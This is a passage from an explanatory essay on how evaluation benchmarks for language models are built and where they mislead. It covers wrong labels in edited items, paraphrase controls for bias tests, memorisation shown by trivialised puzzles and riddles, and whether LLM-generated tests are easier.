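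In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from descriptions of machine-learning experiments. Each of its 1,858 items pairs a proposal based on a published experiment with a version in which a language model has planted a flaw, and the model under test must choose the sounder one. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 items, and from their results Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all the items are valid, with a margin of about five points.

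The invalid items were most common among the items that strong models got wrong. The table groups the items by how many of three leading models chose the original proposal regardless of which version came first.

| Models that chose the original | Items in the test | Items people reviewed | Share of reviewed items judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
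| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

This pattern is expected even if wrong labels are unrelated to the models' real mistakes. On a two-answer test where 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% loses as many points to wrong labels as to its own mistakes (0.95 × 0.05 in each case). Wrong labels account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its true accuracy rises.

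In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks where models already scored highly, and found that faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of them. Some of these items came from small edits by people. In one reading test, a worker tried to make a question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" But the models also made real mistakes on simple questions, and these were easy to overlook while people assumed that all the remaining errors were noise.

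In Ebadian and colleagues' test, most of the items that all three models missed were valid, so label errors don't explain most of those failures. The models also sometimes agreed with the label on invalid items. If the rates in the table hold for the whole test, about 250 items are invalid, and all three models chose the original in about 70 of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three invalid items among the 41 reviewed. For most of the invalid or doubtful items, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but did not agree that it had made the experiment clearly worse. A model could reasonably choose either version of such an item, and might choose the original for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw.

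The way the items were selected may also have raised the share of invalid ones. To make the test harder, Ebadian and colleagues removed items that some models had answered correctly in both orders. This would remove more valid items than invalid ones if models are more likely to match a label when it is correct.

A bigger problem for the formulas is that the model under test may make the same mistakes as the model that rewrote the items. Suppose that 30% of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong. Model A answers 95% of the items correctly, whether or not their labels are right, so it scores 68%. Model B answers 90% of the correctly labelled items correctly, but it misreads half of the others just as the rewriting model did, and so matches their wrong labels. Model B scores 78%, ten points more than model A, although its true accuracy is 17 points lower.

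Wrong labels have changed model rankings in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared models on versions of two image collections with different proportions of wrong labels. When wrong labels were common, the model with the highest score was less likely to be the best on corrected labels.

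## What a drop in score shows under each method

A model can score lower on edited items even if every label is correct. Suppose it answers 95% of the original parcel reports correctly, but only 78% of the reports with a new delivery date. The drop may come from a failure to compare that date with the deadline, which is what the test maker wanted to detect. But some models lose accuracy whenever anyone rewords a text, and a model that saw the original reports in training may repeat the old answers.

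### Models that react to any rewording

Researchers often test medical models for bias by swapping the patient's gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tried this on 919 exam questions from the MedQA dataset, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them.

They then paraphrased one sentence in each question without changing the gender. The same model changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions, compared with 14.9% after the gender swap. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% isn't evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. A version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant, but the paraphrase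 rate was still about four-fifths of the gender-swap rate.

A model that changes one answer in seven after a harmless rewording is unreliable, whatever the reason. The paraphrase baseline matters when a test maker wants to explain why the answers changed.

Some changed answers go from wrong to right, so a model could change 14% of its answers and keep the same accuracy. Its consistency would fall more, because an item counts as consistent only if the model answers every version of it correctly.

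### Why a one-word edit changes more than one thing

The main argument for minimal edits is that changing one thing shows what caused a different result. Yang and colleagues object that nobody can change a fact in a text without also changing words, and a model may react to the words. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's gender, but so does replacing "he" with "she", and the two edits may affect a model differently. They call such an edit a "compound treatment", a term from causal inference, because it combines the change of interest with a particular way of expressing it.

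The same is true of the parcel report. Moving the delivery from 4 March to 10 March makes the parcel late, but it also replaces a one-digit number with a two-digit one. The test maker could have written "the tenth of March" or "the following Monday" instead. If a model's answer depends on the wording, the new date alone doesn't explain the result.

When Young and Matthews swapped both gender and name in their emergency cases, Gemini-3-Flash gave the less urgent rating to the female version 1.34 times as often as to the male version. When they changed only the gender, the ratio was 1.00, so the imbalance appeared only when the name changed too. For DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the ratio was 1.57 when only the gender changed.

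### Paraphrases of the same size

A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and those that altered 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a long rewrite with a light paraphrase would suggest an effect that isn't there.

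They therefore made each paraphrase change about the same share of tokens as the edit it was compared with. For example, one patient, a 28-year-old woman, asks why her arms ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens in her message, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to bring the share of changed tokens within half a percentage point of the target.

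The statistical test compares the two effects on each question *i*:

*Dᵢ* = (change in output after the edit) − (change in output after the paraphrase)

If the fact matters more than the wording, the average of *D* should be above zero, and a paired t-test shows whether it is further above zero than chance would explain. Some questions are so finely balanced that almost any edit changes the model's answer, but pairing keeps them from distorting the result because they contribute to both sides of the subtraction.

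Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability that a model gives to "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap, and about 0.02 for the fall from 95% to 85%. In their simulations, it detected real effects far more often than counts of changed answers did. But it requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for some commercial models, including Claude.

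This kind of baseline works better for minimal edits than for fluent rewrites, because it is hard to reword most of a text by exactly the right amount without changing its meaning. When the edit changed no more than 5% of the tokens, 97.5% of the paraphrases met the target. When it changed more than 20%, only 22% of the paraphrases did, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points.

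Fluent rewrites are better compared with the controls in which the parcel arrives on 3 March and the answer stays the same. Suppose the model scores 95% on the original reports, 88% on these controls and 78% on the rewrites that make the parcel late. Rewriting alone would then account for about seven of the 17 lost points. The other ten would be related to the new answer or to wrong labels, which are more likely when the answer is supposed to change.

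### What remains after the comparison

Yang and colleagues applied their method to MedPerturb, a set of altered patient descriptions. Its makers had concluded that changes in gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. The reanalysis covered 100 descriptions, each edited in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding expressive words such as "really". Two Llama models answered three questions about each patient's care, and Yang and colleagues compared the answers on five measures, for a total of 120 tests.

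Only five of the 120 showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, all for expressive language on the smaller model. None were for gender, but 100 descriptions are too few to rule out a small gender effect. A paraphrase may also shift the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect.

Repeating the unchanged prompt is a weaker control. A model's answers vary between runs, and 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than this variation. Twelve of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with paraphrases, although the statistics used may explain part of the difference. Young and Matthews relied on repeated runs. Gemini-3-Flash changed 0.4% of its ratings when given the same description again and 11.7% after the name and gender swap. The swap clearly had an effect, but repeated runs can't show whether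 the model was responding to the patient's gender or to the different words.

A bias pushes answers one way, whereas rewording usually pushes them both ways, so the direction of the changes helps to tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. This shift rarely changed an answer because the model was seldom that uncertain.

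Their result for DiscrimEval, a benchmark about decisions that affect people's lives, is less convincing for the same reason. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average, a larger shift than in the biographies. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. This analysis compared the size of the shifts but not their direction, so it could have missed a consistent preference.

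### When a model remembers the original

To show whether a model is repeating an answer it learned in training, an edit has to change the correct answer, which paraphrasing doesn't do. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made each of 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, so their numbers must differ by a multiple of three at the start, and no two of 13, 15 and 17 do.

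Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. The edit reverses the answer and leaves no contradiction in the text.

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.2% for OpenAI's o3, the smallest drop, and from 79.4% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest. (The paper's text gives drops of 9.1 and 54 points for these models, but its table implies 13.4 and 61.9.)

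The wrong answers are good evidence of recall. Human annotators checked them for assumptions and reasoning from the original puzzle, and found some in 32 of the 39 wrong answers that OpenAI's o1 gave to trivial versions. In 22 of them, the solution was almost the same as the original puzzle's.

For example, in a famous puzzle about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, the reader must choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. "Bank teller" is correct because the second option adds a condition to the first. In the trivial version, the reader is told that Linda is active in the movement, then must choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. The model o1 still answered "bank teller" and explained the rule about combined conditions, which no longer applied.

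Recall can also produce a correct answer. On the trivial chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the old proof, found that it no longer ruled out the chameleons all becoming one colour, and answered "yes". The failure of that proof doesn't show that they can all turn maroon, but a test that scores only the final answer would give o1 full credit.

If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a parcel was late, an edit that reverses the correct answer leaves the old answer as the only wrong one, so every mistake looks like recall. Questions with many possible answers make it easier to tell recall from bad reasoning, because a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer, while one that reasons badly could give any answer.

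### The same logic in a new setting

A model might also fail the trivial version because it can't do even easy reasoning. To check this, Malek and colleagues had o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrite 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings with the same logic. In one puzzle, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

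The minimal edit is meant to show whether the model is recalling a memorized answer, and the rewrite is meant to show whether it can solve the problem without the familiar wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
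| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |

Every model scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. Malek and colleagues conclude that resemblance to the original puzzles caused at least some of the failures. This is probably right, given what the annotators found, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

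With 64 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the gains of about six puzzles for o1 and about three for o3 don't mean much alone. The improvement across all nine models is more impressive, but they all answered the same 64 puzzles, so a few unusually easy rewrites could have raised every score.

The way Malek and colleagues chose the items also widened the gap. They told the people writing trivial versions to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if the models got them right. For the new settings, they kept a rewrite only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly. Choosing hard items for one column and easy items for the other would produce a gap even if resemblance to the original had no effect.

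Another flaw is that a model may recognise a puzzle in its new setting, which could make the gap too small. Few problems involve pairs that meet and both turn into a third kind. Such recognition might be one reason o1 scored only 59% on problems with supposedly obvious answers, even though the selection favoured easy ones. Some of the rewrites may also have been unclear.

In the smaller experiment, o3 did slightly better on the trivial versions than on the originals, which suggests that the familiar wording didn't hurt it. But its 73% accuracy on those 64 originals means it got about 17 wrong, and it got only 12 of the full 97 wrong in the first experiment. The smaller experiment must have used different runs, grading or wording, so it doesn't cancel the 13-point drop in the larger one.

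A fuller test would also put the original, difficult puzzles into new settings. If o1 scored 77% on the originals because it had memorised them, it should do worse on equally difficult versions with unfamiliar stories. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) made this comparison with famous probability problems, disguising the wording but keeping the mathematics. Many models, especially those that didn't reason step by step before answering, did worse on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem anyway, so a new setting doesn't always remove the effect of memorisation.

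The same tests included a changed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the changed version, the contestant should not switch, but several models still advised switching.

### Edits that look like mistakes

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing the correct answer each time. They describe models' accuracy on the original puzzles as nearly perfect. On the variants, graded by people, the best model, o3, got 59.7% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%, while GPT-4o got 29.5%. They didn't try the variants in new settings, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the errors came from recall or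 poor reasoning.

Some answers do point to recall. In one familiar riddle, a prisoner must choose between deadly rooms. The safest is the one with lions that haven't eaten in three years, because they must be dead. In a variant, the lions haven't eaten in three days. One model still chose that room, on the grounds that the lions would be dead or very weak.

Leftover wording also weakens other variants, as "three days early" does in the parcel report. In one puzzle, ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. The variant reads "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". Its label is 0, since ants that all walk the same way never meet, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4.

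The word "randomly" makes sense only if the ants have a choice, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the writer had garbled the original puzzle. One model's answer explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Reinterpreting the puzzle this way is different from overlooking the change, though both produce the old answer and are marked wrong.

A test maker could separate the two by telling the model that the wording is intentional. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried something close to this with five smaller models. Their new prompt prohibited memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that were not in the text, and accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. However, the prompt also included instructions to work step by step and check answers, which might have helped by themselves.

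### Newer models and riddles without a trick

More recent models still have this problem, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is the day after Sunday.

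Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the edited ones. The human results make it unlikely that the edited riddles were harder or that many had wrong labels. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because each person answered three riddles of each kind in random order and may have noticed that some had no trick, whereas the models received every riddle separately.

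Fascendini and colleagues also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest word for word. For six of the models, the table shows how many riddles each completed almost exactly, along with its accuracy.

| | Riddles recalled | Correct on originals | Correct on edited riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
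| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. This is more direct evidence of recall than a drop in score, because it links the failures to the riddles the model had memorized.

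A model can recall a riddle and still answer an edited version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the originals, but Gemini did far better on the edited versions. It looked for a trick in about 3% of them, compared with about 78% for Claude. Extended reasoning might narrow this difference by giving a model more chance to detect the changed words.

The edits also left a cue in place. In nine of the 30 edited riddles, the question is still how something is possible, although nothing about them seems impossible. A cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday needs no explanation, so asking for one suggests a trick. The human participants mostly coped with this, but it may have misled the models more.

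A small rewrite could test that explanation by replacing "How is this possible?" with a neutral request, such as "Explain the dates." If Claude Opus 4.6 then answered correctly, the original question had probably misled it. If it still named the horse Sunday, memory of the riddle would be the more likely cause.

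## Whether tests written by language models are harder

Some researchers expect language models to write harder tests than people do. A model can produce texts that it can't reliably reason about. Crowd workers may also reuse an easy pattern to work faster and earn more per hour, an incentive that doesn't apply to models.

Gill and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo recreate two human-written tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). Both ask questions about Wikipedia passages and include contrast sets, so models can be scored for consistency as well as accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo worked from the original passages, and the researchers judged its items by the original guidelines.

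This comparison is between human authors and a machine author, not between minimal edits and fluent rewrites. The guidelines required coherent edits from both. For one type of edit, GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to change a single sentence and then make any other changes the passage needed. Separating the effect of the author from that of the method would require people and a model to each write both a minimal edit and a fluent rewrite of the same items.

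### The edits and the prompts

GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions and five types of edit. The first four examples below are its own, and a person wrote the last.

| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (CondaQA) | Expresses a negation differently | A school song is "seldom" heard today, not "rarely" |
| Scope (CondaQA) | Negates something else | Manatees lack molars, not incisors, canines and premolars |
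| Affirmative (CondaQA) | Removes the negation | Two scientists fell out over professional disagreements, not "for unknown reasons" |
| Compositional (DROP) | Adds a step to the question | "How much did average pay rise?" becomes "How much more did pay in finance rise than average pay?" |
| Temporal (DROP) | Changes the order of events | Spain defends Cadiz the year before it regains Bahia, not afterwards |

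Instructions written for crowd workers made poor prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones. After writing each prompt, one researcher judged 16 outputs. When a prompt seemed unlikely to improve further, the same researcher judged a sample of at least 100.

Breaking the task into steps greatly increased the percentage of valid items (see table), and filtering also increased it. For scope edits, GPT-4-Turbo first identified what the sentence negated and wrote a question with that as the answer. It then edited the sentence to change the answer and fitted the new sentence into the passage. For filtering, GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first one that passed a series of checks by a language model.

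| | First prompt, 16 items | Best prompt, 16 items | Best prompt, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 18.7 | 81.2 | 72.8 |
| Paraphrase edits | 75.0 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Scope edits | 0 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| Affirmative edits | 62.5 | 100 | 98.2 |
| DROP questions | 62.5 | 100 | 88.7 |
| Compositional edits | 12.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Temporal edits | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.0 |

Most of the rates were lower in the larger sample. A drop is expected when someone tries several prompts on 16 items and picks the best, because the best score is probably due partly to luck. Errors also compound, because a CondaQA contrast set is usable only if the question and all three edits are valid. If the errors were independent, about 61% of sets would be usable.

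One of the invalid edits has the same fault as the parcel report. The passage reports a complaint that the data in a study of a drug-education programme contradicted the study's conclusions, because the control group was "more likely to resist pressures to take drugs". GPT-4-Turbo changed "resist" to "succumb to", so the data now supported the conclusions, but the passage still described a contradiction. One of the researchers noticed this, though an outside annotator judged the edit valid.

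### What people preferred

Gill and colleagues also recruited 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare generated items with human ones. The annotators imagined that they were building a test, saw the two items in random order, and chose the one that fitted the guidelines better. The counts below follow from the published percentages. (For affirmative edits, the paper gives 20% for the generated version, but the row adds up only if the figure is 29%, or nine items.)

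| | Preferred generated | Preferred human | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrase edits | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Scope edits | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Affirmative edits | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Compositional edits | 6 | 11 | 15 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that people generally preferred the generated edits, but the margin is small. Across all 188 comparisons, people preferred the generated item 56 times and the human-written one 50 times. The annotators judged about 75% of the generated items valid and 73% of the human-written ones.

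The preference looks much stronger in a second analysis, which counts only comparisons where both the annotator and one of the researchers considered the generated item valid. For scope edits, the generated version wins 58% of the time and the human version 21%. But this analysis leaves out faulty generated items and keeps faulty human ones, so it favours the generated items.

The researchers think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, whereas crowd workers interpreted them more freely and sometimes added "extra flair". A test maker reading generated items may therefore see nothing wrong with them, even if they are too easy.

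### How models scored

Before testing any models, the researchers removed generated items that one of them considered invalid. They paid three people to answer each remaining item and kept it only if at least two gave the same answer. This left 44 complete contrast sets for CondaQA and 50 pairs of questions for DROP. They ran each of seven models five times on each test.

The DROP results are average scores, and answers to individual questions can receive partial credit. Consistency is the percentage of pairs in which a model answered both the question and its compositional edit correctly.

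| Model | Score, human | Score, generated | Consistency, human | Consistency, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 61.7 | 83.0 | 30.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 83.9 | 29.2 | 63.6 |
| o3-mini | 75.2 | 92.7 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 | 55.6 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9 | 90.9 | 58.0 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.1 | 77.9 | 23.2 | 48.4 |

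Every model did significantly better on the generated version. GPT-4-Turbo gained about as much as the others, so having written the questions gave it no obvious advantage.

However, the human questions in this comparison, the ones for which experts had written compositional edits, were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on them, but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the whole DROP test set, almost the same as on the generated questions. The researchers checked whether questions with numerical answers made the sample harder, but these can't explain the gap by themselves, because the generated set had even more of them. o3-mini still scored lower on a broader set of human questions, with 84.3 on all the original questions in DROP's contrast sets and 92.7 on the generated ones.

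DROP's crowd workers also had to write questions that an early reading model, BiDAF, could not answer. GPT-4-Turbo had no such requirement, which may partly explain why the human questions were harder.

The CondaQA results are more mixed. Here, consistency is the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of the passage.

| Model | Accuracy, human | Accuracy, generated | Consistency, human | Consistency, generated |
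|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 32.6 | 50.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 53.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 40.9 | 44.5 |

Six models were more accurate on the generated questions than on the original CondaQA questions, and Llama 3.3 did equally well on both. Some of the difference may come from the extra check on the generated questions, which would have removed ambiguous ones. A few of the original questions may be ambiguous, since people answer 91.9% of them correctly.

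Average consistency hardly differed, at 43% for the human version and 45% for the generated one. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 were significantly less consistent on the generated version. Both had trouble with the generated affirmative edits, and the researchers found no pattern in the models' mistakes.

The models' consistency rankings were also almost reversed between the two versions of CondaQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on the human version and last on the generated one, while GPT-4o went from last to first. Some of this is probably chance, because with only 44 contrast sets each figure has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. On DROP, the models ranked in nearly the same order by score on both versions. Still, using the generated CondaQA instead of the original could lead someone to choose a different model.

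### Why the generated questions may be easier

The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for those written by crowd workers. One passage describes Sigma Octantis, a star more than one degree from the south celestial pole and barely visible on a clear night. A crowd worker asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer, a reader has to consider both the star's position and its faintness. GPT-4-Turbo asked whether navigators would consider the star reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, and a reader could guess the answer without the passage.

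DROP has similar examples. Given a report on an American football game, a crowd worker asked how much longer the last touchdown was than the first. GPT-4-Turbo asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which the report answers by describing his last one as "his second of the game".

The researchers focused on making the items valid, and they leave open whether a different kind of prompt would produce harder ones. Selecting for validity could plausibly make a test easier. If a question is hard to understand, the model checking it is more likely to misjudge whether it meets the guidelines, and may reject it. The questions that pass will tend to be ones that models understand.

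Filtering with a language model makes grammar tests easier for language models. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Several native speakers had already judged every pair, so Tang and Qu could tell whether a filter was removing bad pairs or good ones.

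In the main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each sentence from 1 to 5 and flagged a pair if the sentence labeled acceptable didn't get the higher rating. Ten small models were then tested on the pairs. Among pairs whose labels most speakers supported, accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Removing the flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

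In one pair from Quebec French, 11 of 12 speakers preferred a sentence with the word "copinages" to the same sentence with the borrowed word "plugs". Six of the seven model-based filters flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. Tang and Qu suggest that the filters and the tested models share such preferences because both learned from similar text, though they didn't test this.

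Accuracy was also 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge disputed, so part of the effect comes from pairs that are hard for everyone. But the gap was larger for all seven filters. The main filter removed 426 of the 1,693 Quebec French pairs, including 341 whose labels speakers supported, and kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels speakers didn't support.

The order of the ten models barely changed, so this kind of filtering would not explain the reversed ranking on CondaQA, but it could explain some of the higher scores. To find out, Gill and colleagues would need to have people check the questions that the filters rejected, then test the models on the valid ones.

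### Generated tests that came out harder

Machine-written questions are not always easier. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) had language models write new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Eight models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, but their ranking did not change.

MMLU had been public for years, so the models may have memorised some of the original questions, which would make any new version look harder. Faulty questions could also lower the scores. Human annotators judged about 85% of questions valid in a separate sample written from other documents. Suppose the same rate applied to the new exam, and a model answered 90% of the valid questions correctly and matched the answer key on a quarter of the invalid ones, as it would by guessing among four options.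 It would score about 80%, ten points lower than on the valid questions alone, even if no question was harder. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring validity and difficulty separately when language models write tests.

Another result from Shashidhar and colleagues suggests that the most valid questions may not be the most demanding. Of the models that wrote questions, o3-mini had the highest validity, at 96%, but its questions were not very varied and often asked for routine calculations. DeepSeek V3 did well on both validity and variety, so a test maker doesn't necessarily have to give up one for the other.

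A test maker can also set out to make questions harder. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes edits to grade-school maths questions based on hypotheses about what makes such questions hard. Of eight small models, five did worse on the 141 questions edited to be harder. The accuracy of one version of Mistral-7B fell from 39.7% to 19.9%. But two models did better on these questions, so an edit that makes a question harder for one model may not do so for another.

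### Keeping the items that models fail

The surest way to get a low score is to write many items and keep the ones that models get wrong. This finds difficult items if models share a weakness, but it also collects mislabelled ones, such as the parcel report with the extended deadline, where a careful model answers correctly and is marked wrong.

Suppose a test maker has 1,000 rewritten parcel reports, 100 of them with the wrong label. A model with a true accuracy of 90% fails 90 of the 900 correctly labelled reports. It also appears to fail 90 of the 100 mislabelled ones, so half of its 180 apparent failures are mislabelled reports. The table also shows what happens if the test maker then keeps only the reports that a second, equally accurate model fails, assuming the two models' mistakes are independent. The last column shows the expected score of a third such model.

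| Reports kept | Correct label | Wrong label | Share with wrong label | Third model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 | 10% | 82% |
| Those the first model fails | 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Those both models fail | 9 | 81 | 90% | 18% |

The whole drop in measured accuracy comes from wrong labels, which make the test seem to get much harder. The third model still answers 90% of the reports correctly at every stage.

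Real models often fail the same items and sometimes match a wrong label, so the share of wrong labels usually grows more slowly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that in image collections, this share rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the selection halved the number of images. At that rate, cutting 1,000 parcel reports to 180 would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 23%, not 50%.

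Strict selection can still greatly increase the share of wrong labels. In the image collection ImageNet-V2, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled. But *Hard or Mislabeled?* found no measurable increase in ImageNet-A, whose images were also chosen because a classifier got them wrong. About 10% of its labels were wrong, compared with 11% in the ordinary ImageNet. The figures for text may differ.

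Edited texts are vulnerable to mislabeling because their labels often come from the instruction given to the editor, not from a reading of the result. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious items in language-model tests by hand and found that the most common problem was a label derived from how the item was constructed. Some tests had also inherited wrong labels from older ones and repeated them across many generated variants.

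Gill and colleagues chose not to select questions based on whether models failed them. They also doubt that rewriting prompts until models fail would be much better, because it is the same kind of search and every round would need new human checks. One round of human answers cost them $1,744.

A test maker who keeps only the items a model fails can save money by checking labels after that selection. In the parcel example, someone would read 180 reports instead of 1,000 and end up with 90 correctly labelled reports that the first model had failed. A new model's score on those 90 would show whether they were hard in general or only for the first model.

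## Ways to rewrite a text and still know the correct answer

Reading every rewrite is the most reliable way to find wrong labels, but it is slow and expensive. To cut down on reading, a test maker can have a program check each rewrite, restrict what the language model may change, or settle all the facts before anyone writes the text. These methods make wrong labels rarer but don't eliminate them.

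### Checking a rewrite statement by statement

In the fact-checking experiments by Cen and colleagues, similarity and fluency scores missed most of the changed claims because they rate a sentence as a whole. The researchers' own check, AtomEval, looks for each part of the original claim separately. One of their false claims is "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", while the evidence gives the year as 2007. The check has four steps:

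1. A small language model splits the original claim into simple statements. Each has a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect whether it is true, such as a date, a quantity or the word "not". This claim might become two statements, that the film is American and that someone made it in 2010.
2. The program turns each statement back into a sentence, and an entailment model judges whether the rewrite implies it.
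3. Separate rules compare dates, months, quantities and words such as "only".
4. The rewrite passes only if every statement from the original claim survives steps 2 and 3.

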